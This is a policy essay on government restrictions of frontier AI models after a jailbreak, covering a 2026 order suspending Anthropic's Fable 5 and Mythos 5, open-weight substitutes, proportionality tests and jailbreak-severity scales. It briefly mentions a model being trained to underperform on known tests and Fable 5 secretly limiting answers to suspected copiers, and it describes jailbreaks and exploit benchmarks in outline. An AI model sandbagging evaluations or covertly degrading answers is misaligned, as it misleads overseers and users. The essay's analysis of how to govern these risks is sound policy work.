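Critics of early regulation argue that it imposes definite costs to prevent speculative harms. *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* contrasts Europe's "regulate-first" approach with America's "try-first" one, and warns of damage to growth, small businesses and national security. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Free to Prosper* recommends that Congress act where existing laws have demonstrably fallen short. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) also favours light-touch rules in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. Elsewhere, Londono warns that a government that responds to each advance with tougher rules will probably impose even harsher ones when more powerful models arrive.

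Some evidence supports these critics. Forecasters expected AI to help novices in the Boston laboratory trial much more than it measurably did. A government that had banned the models because of those forecasts would have made people give up a lot for an uncertain benefit. Early rules can also be hard to remove, and officials who block a useful product rarely find out what people would have done with it.

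The main objection to waiting is that conclusive evidence of a catastrophic risk may be the catastrophe itself. Regulators can often learn about ordinary products from small accidents, but an engineered epidemic might come with no smaller ones before it. Restricting the model may also be harder by then, because businesses depend on it or people have downloaded its weights. Cyber attacks, by contrast, happen constantly, and most do limited damage. Officials can therefore learn more from real incidents and have less reason to act on forecasts alone. The exception is when a model might help someone disable something like a national power grid.

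Policymakers can get evidence that a model is dangerous before it harms anyone. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that they should use modelling, simulations, adversarial testing and comparisons with past cases as well as observed harm. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) also counts developers' own warnings as evidence. Baird argues that because companies rarely lobby for their own regulation, the debate about whether government should act ought to be over when they do. That goes too far, because developers can also gain from their warnings, for example if these lead to rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. The warnings are a good reason to test models independently, as Baird also recommends, but they don't show that any particular restriction would work.

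Waiting for a test can be worthwhile only if its result could change the decision. In the invented example, suppose officials think the small and large effects are equally likely. If they restrict the model now, the average benefit and the cost are both $5 million, so they gain nothing on average. If they instead spend a month on a test that reveals the true effect, and restrict the model for the other 11 months only if the effect is large, they gain about $2.75 million half the time and nothing otherwise, or about $1.4 million on average. Waiting is better in this case, even allowing for the risk of an attack during that month.

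If the possible loss were $200 billion, the restriction would be worthwhile whether its effect was small or large. Waiting a month for the test would cost about $41 million on average and could not change the decision. So even with the same uncertainty, it can be right to wait for the test when the threat is ordinary cybercrime, but to restrict the model without waiting when the threat is an epidemic.

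Sunstein suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence might justify more research, stronger evidence telling the public about the risk, and still stronger evidence controls. For an AI model, officials could require a test after a worrying benchmark score, or a fix after a repeatable jailbreak that gives useful weapons advice. To suspend the model, they would need evidence that the danger is serious and that milder measures would not be enough, although they could accept weaker evidence for a short suspension if the possible loss were extreme.

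### Rules agreed in advance

Governments and developers can settle part of this dispute before a dangerous model exists by agreeing on what they will do if tests find a particular ability. For example, they might agree that a developer must limit detailed virology answers to vetted scientists if its model lets novices complete a set of laboratory tasks at twice the usual rate. The limit would end once new safeguards passed an agreed test.

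Such a rule has advantages over an improvised order. Developers know what to test for and can prepare safeguards before launch. Officials have less room to target a company they dislike, because they choose the threshold before they know who will cross it. Developers and officials can also debate how much risk is acceptable without a deadline of a few hours, whereas in June they had to argue about the facts, the standard and the remedy all at once.

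Companies already set their own thresholds, but they can also change them. In October 2026, the White House and some of the leading AI companies released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomes it as a step towards a standard for self-regulation but says it leaves important questions open. Because the commitment is voluntary, it depends on companies continuing to honour it when that becomes expensive.

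The hardest part is choosing what to measure. The amount of computing used in training is easy to count but only roughly indicates what a model can do. Benchmarks are quick but can mislead. Human trials are more realistic but slower, and even the Boston trial was too small to rule out a doubling of novices' success. A developer might also train a model to do badly on a known test while keeping the underlying skill.

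A workable rule would combine a quick benchmark test with a slower human trial. A high benchmark score could trigger a cheap, temporary safeguard, and the trial's results could determine whether to keep, tighten or remove it. The rule should also specify what happens if the trial is late or inconclusive. Otherwise, the developer has a reason to delay the trial if the safeguard lapses without a result, and officials have a reason to delay it if the safeguard stays in place.

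## Do restrictions on one developer stop attackers?

Restricting one model usually delays attackers instead of stopping them, and the length of the delay depends on what they wanted the model for. Older models could already do what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do, so the June order caused no delay for that task. An attacker who wanted the exploit-writing skill of Mythos 5 might have had to wait several months for an equally good model that anyone could download. A delay makes people safer only if defenders use the time well, and the order took the models away from defenders too.

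### How soon a substitute appears

An attacker who loses access to one model can switch to another company's service, or download an open-weight model that nobody can then take away. Researchers measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones by checking when a closed model first matched a new open-weight model's score. The estimates below come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, makes the GLM models.

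| Date (2026) | Source | Open-weight model | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Epoch AI | Best models since January, on average | General | 4 months |
| July | AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| July | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| July | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| October | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| December | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |
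| December | Raschka | Amazon Ergo | General | 177 days |

AISI had measured a cyber gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so open-weight models have caught up somewhat, but the October figure is no evidence that the gap is still shrinking. The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* put it at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare their models for the public questions. On another index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored two points above Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and three below its Opus 5.5 in October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

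Averages can hide a sudden jump, and AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its figures when open-weight models would match Mythos Preview. By December, AISI had found that Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as the newer Mythos 5 at attacking undefended networks. Moonshot had published Kimi's weights on 4 November, less than five months after Mythos 5 came out. So even a permanent ban on Mythos 5 would have kept that ability from a determined attacker for about five months at most, unless Moonshot needed American models to build its own.

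Some Chinese developers may well need American models to build their own. The software company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. If Graphistry is right, restricting American models could also slow the development of Chinese substitutes. But the June order left GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 available, and Katie Moussouris writes in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that Chinese developers kept using GPT-5.5. To slow these developers, the government would probably have to limit bulk use of every leading American model.

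Some attackers can switch models more easily than others. A casual criminal may give up when a familiar chatbot refuses, but Lutnick's letter named military intelligence users in China and Russia, who are among the people best able to find another model or build one. Cost is not much of an obstacle to switching. AISI estimated that a long attack on a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for Opus 4.6.

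### Did GLM-5.2 replace the restricted models?

Z.ai began offering GLM-5.2 to subscribers on 13 June, the day after the order, and published the weights on 16 June. Some commentators took this as proof that the order was futile. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, wrote that GLM-5.2 was on par with one of America's most restricted models at finding software flaws. Sivesind cited the Wall Street Journal and a test by Semgrep, which sells tools for finding such flaws.

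Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) doesn't support a claim that strong, because Semgrep tested neither Mythos nor Fable. It also looked for only one kind of flaw, in which a website returns a record without checking that the user is allowed to see it. Any logged-in user can then read someone else's data by changing an ID number in a request.

Semgrep ran the models on real open-source applications and gave each an F1 score, which combines the share of real flaws a model finds with the share of its reports that are correct. GLM-5.2 scored 39%, which is what a model would score if it found 32% of the flaws and half of its reports were correct. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, scored 37% with Opus 4.6 and 28% with newer versions of Opus, although Semgrep's text gives a single figure of 32% for Claude Code. Semgrep cautions that the results come from one task, one dataset and one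 run.

The software around the model affected the results more than the choice of model did. Opus 4.8 scored 53% inside Semgrep's own system, which lists the places where such a flaw could occur and points the model at them. Graphistry found a similar effect on 59 security challenges. GLM-5.2 solved 28, as many as some closed models, but Claude Opus solved 35 with Graphistry's software around it, according to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*. An attacker can therefore partly make up for a weaker model with better software. Schneier on Security's *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (2026) makes this point too, and concludes that a ban can at best delay the problem.

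CAISI ran a better test of the skill that officials feared. It gave models 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web programs, along with the fix for each, and scored how powerful an exploit they could build. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, Opus 4.8 38%, GPT-5.5 41% and Mythos Preview 57%. So GLM-5.2 was not a substitute for Mythos in writing exploits. But GLM-5.2 could probably do the kind of code review in Amazon's report, since Anthropic says Kimi K2.7 could, and GLM-5.2 easily beat Kimi K2.7 in Semgrep's test. An attacker would not have needed a jailbreak, because GLM-5.2 never refused in ten exploit-writing tasks, although it refused most openly malicious requests.

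### What defenders lost

On Sunday 14 June, a group led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, sent an open letter to Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, asking them to lift the controls. It had just over 40 signatures that evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and nearly 150 two days later, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories included Moussouris, the computer scientist Paul Vixie, security executives from Adobe and Zoom, the chief executive of the security company Sophos, and a former chief responsible AI officer of the NSA.

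The signatories argued that models like Mythos are "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, SC Media reports. In their view, Amazon's technique only got Fable 5 to review code for security, which shouldn't count as an attack skill. They said GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models and Kimi K2.7 could do the same. They added that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind and that the Chinese government probably had better ones in private. They concluded that the order had taken the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". They still wanted rules, provided these rest on scientific evidence and a democratic process and restrict models no more than public safety requires.

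Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security startup, objected that the letter's statements contradict each other. They are in tension, because if other models were just as good, defenders could use them too and lost little. But if Fable 5 was much better, attackers also stood to gain from it. Stamos partly answered this by saying that Fable 5 could show that a flaw was real, but only the Mythos models could turn it into a complete attack by themselves. Fable 5 could therefore be worth more to defenders than to attackers. This argument applies only to Fable 5, however, and Korman pointed out that most defenders never had access to Mythos. Many signatories also run or work for companies that sell security products, so they had a commercial interest in keeping the models.

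Organisations with access to Mythos were using it to look for flaws and test their defences when the shutdown came, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Camille Stewart Gloster, a cyber official under President Biden, said the order shortened the limited time defenders had to prepare. Neither she nor the signatories estimated how many flaws went unfixed as a result. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, and Anthropic's older models stayed available, so most customers probably lost less than Legion says it did.

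The new classifier has had a longer effect than the shutdown because it still hinders some defensive work. Moussouris adds that few of the organisations most in need of help will ever qualify for Mythos. Anthropic has since made it easier for defenders to apply for fewer restrictions, but they still have to apply.

### Can defenders patch first?

A delay is most valuable when only defenders have the better model. In *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* (Ferren), a former Pentagon cyber strategist says that after Mythos Preview appeared, the White House planned for American companies and agencies to fix as many flaws as they could before adversaries had similar tools.

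Mozilla's Firefox browser provides some of the best evidence that this can work. The company used an early version of Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws and fixed them in a single release, according to its *The zero-days are numbered*. Earlier work with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months. Attackers who later get an equally good model can't use those flaws against anyone who has updated the browser.

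However, this is evidence for trusted access, not for the June order, which kept Mythos 5 from defenders as well for two weeks. A count of fixes also doesn't measure how many attacks they prevented, because nobody knows which flaws attackers would have found.

Fixing a flaw can temporarily help attackers, because the fix reveals the flaw. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox fixes, and eight complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows. By October, the open-weight GLM-5.3 could do this too. Epoch AI used it to attack six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, through flaws whose fixes Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Patching first therefore mainly protects people who update quickly. A critic of open release argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that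 hospitals can't adapt as fast as ransomware gangs, which can change tactics in a week.

Defenders also have little time. In August, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* urged people to use the "defenders' window" before AI-enabled attacks became much more widespread. For abilities at the level of Mythos Preview, that window lasted at most seven months, from the start of Project Glasswing in April until Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

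### Controlling open-weight models

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control of every copy people download. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work then, but only "at the right chokepoints".

Most of a developer's opportunities to prevent misuse come before it publishes a model. It can test the model, try to remove dangerous skills, as Moonshot did, or delay the release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks and gave selected security partners access first. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary measure with the lasting registration rules at OpenAI and Anthropic. Two weeks is enough to fix a few urgent software flaws but not to get the fixes installed everywhere.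 Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find such flaws, and by its own figures GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 at finding known ones.

The US government can make it harder for a Chinese company to build a model, although it can't order the company to keep the weights private. Ferren wants the Commerce Department to close the loopholes through which Chinese firms get advanced American-designed chips. That may not be enough, because Z.ai purportedly trained GLM-5.2 entirely on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*. Chip controls could still have made the work slower or more expensive. The US government has more influence over American developers of open-weight models, such as Amazon, but The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary reviews don't yet cover open models.

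After a model is published, governments can only act on the services around it. Websites can stop distributing it, and cloud companies can refuse to rent computers to suspicious customers. Refusing rentals can hinder some attackers from using a model as large as GLM-5.2, because its roughly 750 billion parameters require far more computing power than an ordinary laptop has. Neither measure would stop a government or a wealthy criminal group with its own machines. Both could also hurt defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's test agents attacked it in July.

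### Cooperation and trust

Critics also predicted that the order would make developers less willing to work with government testers. A legal expert asked Bloomberg Government why any company would cooperate if it thought the government was taking drastic action based on inaccurate results. So far, developers have appeared more willing. Anthropic promised officials more help with testing, and OpenAI assisted CAISI's tests of GPT-5.6. But both companies had reason to fear an order if they refused, and outsiders can't see whether developers now look less hard for problems they would have to report.

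Stamos predicted a different kind of damage, telling Axios that the order had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research". This has proved too pessimistic, since OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes that let vetted defenders do such work. His warning applies better to the public Fable 5, because its classifier is stricter.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly told other G7 leaders that the order showed the danger of relying on American models. Advisers quoted in SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* recommend that companies plan for losing a model as they would for losing a cloud provider. Ferren predicts that allies won't adopt models that Washington can cut off without warning. He partly blames Anthropic, which apologised on 11 June after it emerged that Fable 5 had been secretly limiting its answers to users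 suspected of trying to copy it.

None of this shows that a government or a large company has abandoned American models. GLM-5.2 reached the top of the open-weight rankings within a week of the order, but it might have done so anyway, since CAISI considers it probably the best open-weight model of its time. If customers want a backup, an open-weight model is an obvious choice, because its developer can't withdraw it. A sudden shutdown meant to prevent misuse could then push some users towards models with weaker safeguards.

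### Why biology may differ

Restricting biological help harms defenders less than restricting cyber help. Almost every organisation that runs software has to find and fix flaws, but few people need detailed advice on making a virus more dangerous, and most of the people who need it work in laboratories that a developer can vet. The filters still block harmless questions, and Moussouris mentions one that reacted to bee flatulence, but having to look elsewhere for an answer to such a question does much less harm than missing a flaw in a hospital's network.

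Delaying attackers by a few months can do lasting good against cyberattacks, because software flaws stay fixed once people have fixed them. A released virus can't be fixed this way, and it keeps spreading during the months it takes to develop and distribute a vaccine, even when everything goes well. A restriction therefore only postpones the danger of a biological attack unless governments use the delay to screen orders for synthetic DNA, prepare vaccines or do similar work.

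Substitutes therefore matter even more in biology. If an open-weight model gives the same dangerous help, restricting hosted models achieves little, and nobody can withdraw the help later. It is unclear how close open-weight models are to giving such help. AISI's estimate of the gap covers only cyber. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, but it did not check whether the answers were correct. An attacker would still need laboratory skills and materials. But if a model can give such help, the best time to act is before anyone publishes its weights.

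## When is a restriction proportionate?

A restriction that only delays attackers can still be justified if the delay does more good than the restriction does harm to everyone else. Courts in Europe, Canada and elsewhere judge such trade-offs with a four-part proportionality test. American courts do not generally use this test, although strict scrutiny overlaps with it, so they would not have used it to decide a case about the June order. The test still helps sort the arguments about that order, because each part depends on different facts.

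### The four parts of the test

The test grew out of 19th-century Prussian law on police powers, and Germany's Constitutional Court developed it after the Second World War. Canada's Supreme Court set out its own version in *R v Oakes* (1986). Lord Reed gave a widely cited British version in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* (2013), in which a court considers:

1. Legitimate aim: whether the objective is important enough to justify limiting a right.
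2. Suitability: whether the measure has a rational connection to the objective.
3. Necessity: whether a less intrusive measure would do, without unacceptably compromising the objective.
4. Balance: whether the harm to the people affected outweighs the importance of the objective, to the extent that the measure will contribute to it.

A measure has to pass all four parts. The last few words of the fourth mean that only the danger removed by the restriction counts.

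The facts of *Bank Mellat* resemble the June dispute in some ways. In 2009 the British Treasury ordered the country's financial firms to stop dealing with an Iranian bank, because it feared the bank's services could help Iran build nuclear weapons. Nobody doubted that preventing this was a legitimate aim. A majority of the Supreme Court still struck down the order, partly because the Treasury had singled out one bank for a risk that other Iranian banks also posed, and had not justified the distinction.

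Necessity requires officials to choose the mildest measure that works well enough. For example, a new classifier that blocks 60% of requests for help with a pathogen would be milder than suspending the model, but it might not work well enough, because an attacker could keep trying until a request gets through.

Courts also vary in how closely they check officials' judgment. In *Fedesa* (1990), makers of veterinary medicines challenged a European ban on giving growth hormones to livestock. The EU's Court of Justice agreed that authorities must choose the least onerous of several suitable measures. But it gave legislators wide discretion in farm policy, said it would strike down only a "manifestly inappropriate" measure, and upheld the ban. Under such a lenient test, a court could uphold a restriction on an AI model even if the restriction was a poor decision.

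### The European Commission's criteria for precaution

The four-part test works best when officials know roughly how dangerous something is. In its *Communication on the precautionary principle* (2000), the European Commission set out criteria for cases in which they don't. Officials must first identify a potentially dangerous effect and evaluate the science as fully as they can. If the risk remains uncertain and they decide to act, their measures should meet six criteria:

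- They are proportional to the chosen level of protection.
- They do not discriminate, so comparable situations get the same treatment unless there are objective grounds for a difference.
- They are consistent with measures already taken in similar areas.
- They take account of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting.
- Officials review them as new scientific data arrive.
- They make clear who must produce the missing evidence.

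Non-discrimination and consistency are easy to confuse. Restricting one company's model but not an equally dangerous rival model would be discriminatory. Banning all models that write exploits would treat those models alike, but it would be inconsistent if security companies needed no licence to sell ordinary software that does the same job.

The Commission also warned against aiming for zero risk, which rarely exists. That warning matters for AI because officials reportedly demanded that Anthropic provide safeguards nobody could bypass. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof, published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. The institute is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the June order. A developer can make jailbreaks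 rarer and harder to find, but a restriction that lasts until jailbreaks are impossible would never end.

EU judges also require some evidence of risk. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), they upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed although the science was incomplete, but held that officials can't base a precaution on a purely hypothetical risk. The risk that someone might find a jailbreak is close to hypothetical, since it applies to every AI model, but a repeatable jailbreak that produces a working exploit is evidence of an actual risk.

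### Seven questions about a model

Together, the test and the criteria lead to seven questions about any proposed restriction.

| Question | Where it matters most | Evidence that would support restricting the model |
|---|---|---|
| How severe and reversible is the harm? | Aim and balance | An attack could kill many people or cause damage that nobody can repair |
| How much uplift is there over other tools? | Suitability and balance | People do clearly better with this model than with older models and the internet |
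| How reliable is the evidence? | All four parts | Someone without a stake in the result has repeated the test |
| Would a milder measure do? | Necessity | Testers still get dangerous help after a fix or a limit on one capability |
| Who bears the cost? | Balance | Few lawful users need the capability, and those who do can get access |
| Are equally capable models treated alike? | Non-discrimination | Comparable models face the same limit or have better safeguards |
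| What would end the restriction? | Review | Officials have named a date, or a test that the developer could pass |

It makes sense to investigate early whether a model gives attackers anything new (its "uplift"). If it does not, restricting it fails the suitability test, because the restriction would not help prevent an attack, however severe. If it does, the severity of the possible harm affects how sure officials need to be before restricting it.

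Judging whether a restriction treats developers equally requires comparing their safeguards as well as their models' capabilities. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, reports tests of four frontier models under identical conditions, measuring how much it would cost an attacker to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, while those on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300.

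A government that restricted Fable 5 over one bypass would need a reason not to restrict those two as well. One possible reason is that weak safeguards matter less on a model with less knowledge. FAR.AI published its results on 29 July, after Anthropic had added its new classifier, so they don't show how the version from early June would have performed.

### The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

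In early July, Anthropic published a fuller draft of the jailbreak scoring scheme it had proposed when the June controls ended. It called the scale Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) and was still working on it with its Glasswing partners, including Amazon.

An assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes. The first two measure what an attacker gains, and the other two measure how soon the jailbreak could become a real problem.

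| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools, including weaker models, do the same | The model gives expert-level results or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or kinds of attack it works on | It works on a single flaw | It works on many different targets or techniques |
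| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works with one prompt, on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

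Capability gain depends on how much hacking skill the model supplies, while ease of weaponization depends on how much skill with language models the attacker needs. If an attacker spent weeks crafting prompts to get an exploit that no other tool could write, the jailbreak would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

Inaccurate answers also reduce how much a model adds to an attacker's capability. If a model reports 100 possible flaws and only three are real, the attacker still needs an expert to identify the real ones.

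The assessor adds the four scores to get one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. But if the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, even if it is public and anyone can use it.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives an example from each end of the CJS scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour for many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4. A jailbreak that produces a harmless example of SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands through a website's input, is rated CJS-0 because ordinary tutorials contain the same material.

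An assessor can raise the calculated level but can't lower it. They can raise it if the model reveals a severe, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, if nobody can fix the jailbreak soon, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with other known jailbreaks.

### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. The flaw was in Log4j, a program that a great many computer systems use to record their activity. Attackers could run their own code on a system by getting it to record a specially written line of text.

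In the first version of the example, someone jailbreaks an imaginary model in December 2021 and gets it to find the Log4Shell flaw. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could find it then, so the capability gain is large and the jailbreak is severe. In the later version, someone gets a present-day model to find the same flaw. Every security scanner now detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0. The model's output is essentially the same in both versions, but other available tools have improved.

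The moving baseline gives officials a reason to review restrictions regularly. A jailbreak that justified a suspension in January may give attackers nothing new by July. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) similarly says that an ability that is advanced today may become common defensive practice. The Forum is an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

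A score can fall without the world becoming safer. Log4Shell is less dangerous now largely because people have updated their systems. But if a model's capability gain drops to zero only because a careless company released an equally powerful model, attackers have more help than before. Restricting the first model would then achieve little, but the lower score would not reflect the increase in risk.

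It is also unclear whether assessors should count what attackers can get from rival models that are easy to jailbreak. Anthropic's baseline includes "comparable publicly deployed resources". If this covers what people can get from a jailbroken rival, one developer's weak safeguards make jailbreaks of every other developer's models count as less severe. If it covers only what rivals provide with their safeguards working, assessors will overestimate how much an attacker gains from a jailbreak.

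### What the scale leaves out

The CJS scale measures jailbreaks, not restrictions, so it covers only some of the seven questions. A score doesn't indicate how many lawful users a suspension would affect, whether a milder measure would work, or how certain the assessor is about the facts. Anthropic says it will start work on a temporary fix as soon as it confirms a jailbreak at the most severe level, but it has not proposed what governments should do at each level.

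Adding up the four scores can also overrate a jailbreak that gives attackers only slightly more than existing tools, because it can still earn points for being broad, easy and public. Anthropic's draft lets assessors raise a score that is too low but not lower one that is too high. The final score therefore depends heavily on whether assessors judge the capability gain to be zero or tiny, and a company and a government may disagree about that.

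Resilient Cyber criticises Anthropic's draft for lacking context. A jailbroken model that answers customers' questions can do much less damage than one that operates a company's computers by itself, even if the same prompt works on both. Resilient Cyber draws on experience with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the 0-to-10 scale for software flaws on which Anthropic modelled its draft. US agencies long used CVSS scores to decide how quickly to fix flaws, although the scores didn't reflect whether anyone was exploiting a flaw or whether attackers could reach it. The cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced the rules based on these scores with a method that includes such facts.

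The other main criticism is that Anthropic drafted the scale that would rate its own models, with partners that include other AI developers. Anthropic would often benefit from a low score. It also has a say in which tools count as the baseline, which matters because the whole dispute in June was about whether weaker models could do the same thing. These interests don't make the draft wrong, but an outside body would be more credible. Resilient Cyber suggests the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which has been developing its own scoring system for AI flaws. Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of that project and Anthropic is represented there, so both have an interest in it too.

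Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* on 10 November that the industry's own organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, had since proposed a CVSS-style rating system. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes. The Forum represents more of the industry than Anthropic does, but its proposal still comes from the companies whose models would be rated.

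CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from a Washington think tank, offers an alternative that the government would run. CAISI and the NSA would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and judge it on four axes:

- Universality: whether it works for one prompt, many in one field, or many across several fields.
- Depth: whether it works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long task that the model carries out by itself.
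- Unlocks: how dangerous the resulting help is, and whether people could already get it elsewhere.
- Diffusion: how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak.

CNAS does link the response to severity. As the risk rises, officials would move from a fix for one jailbreak to broader changes in the safeguards, then identity checks, and finally an end to public access. They could also help likely targets strengthen their defences, which would not burden the model's users. Because CNAS gives no scores or weights, officials would have more freedom than under the CJS scale to use good judgment, but also to reach the answer they want.

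### Could a biological version work?

A scale for biological jailbreaks could still measure a jailbreak against other available tools, but it would need different axes. Under Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak that works on only one software flaw scores zero for breadth. In biology, good instructions for one dangerous virus might be enough for a catastrophe, so a narrow jailbreak could be as serious as a broad one.

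The top score for capability gain also fits biology poorly. It goes to jailbreaks that produce expert-level work or speed up experts, because a novice with a hacking tool usually does limited damage. In biology, developers also worry about novices, since far more people could attempt an attack if it no longer took years of training.

A measure of ease of weaponization would have to include the work that remains after prompting the model. Someone may be able to run an exploit within minutes of getting it from a model, but using laboratory instructions still requires materials, equipment and practical skill. A scale for biological weapons should record which of these obstacles the model removes.

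Measuring the gain would be the hardest part. Anthropic could check its claims about the Amazon report by giving the same coding tasks to other models. A comparable biological test would be far slower because people would have to do laboratory work with each model. Assessors might have to assign a provisional score from benchmarks and experts' opinions, then correct it later. They would need to be able to raise or lower the score, whereas Anthropic's draft allows correction in only one direction.

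Existing tests can supply part of the score. For each of 54 models, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets past the safeguards against biological misuse. The chance was 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026. This figure doesn't measure whether the model's answer is correct or would help someone who already has a textbook.

Another approach is to rate whole models instead of jailbreaks. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that US science, health and security agencies set hazard levels for AI within six months, with required safeguards for each level. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and loss of control. They would be based on the government's categories for nuclear facilities and its biosafety levels, which match a laboratory's precautions to the germs it handles.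 An AI model is harder to classify than a virus, because the model's abilities change whenever its developer updates it or users connect it to new tools.

### The June order on the government's facts

To apply the test to the June order, suppose first that the government was right that Amazon's technique gave the public Mythos-level hacking abilities that no other available model had, and that Amodei refused to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5. While the model was still offline, CNAS wrote that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken it.

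On these facts, the order had a legitimate aim and was suitable. Attackers would have lost a model they couldn't easily replace, at least until comparable ones appeared a few months later. Anthropic produced its new classifier within 18 days, so even a short suspension could have covered the most dangerous period.

It is harder to show that the order was necessary. If Anthropic refused a request, the government had good reason to issue a binding order, but it could have issued a less restrictive one. For example, it could have told Anthropic to send all programming requests to Opus 4.8 until the new classifier was ready, so that everyone could keep using Fable 5 for other work. Fable 5 already diverted other risky requests to a weaker model, although only Anthropic knows how quickly it could have extended this to all programming.

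The government has an even weaker case for including Mythos 5, whose vetted users didn't need a jailbreak. If officials were worried that a China-linked group had access to Mythos, they could have required Anthropic to cut off the suspected users and recheck the rest.

A brief suspension of Fable 5 would probably pass the final part of the test, because customers had barely begun to rely on the model and the feared attacks could have been serious. On its own facts, the government could therefore justify such a suspension if no partial limit would have worked. But the order it issued was not justified, because it also covered Mythos 5.

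### The June order on Anthropic's facts

If Anthropic was right that the technique gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, the order fails on suitability, because taking Fable 5 away did not make attackers any less capable. The jailbreak would score CJS-0, regardless of how easy it was to use. According to Anthropic, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and inexpensive model, could reproduce the single exploit.

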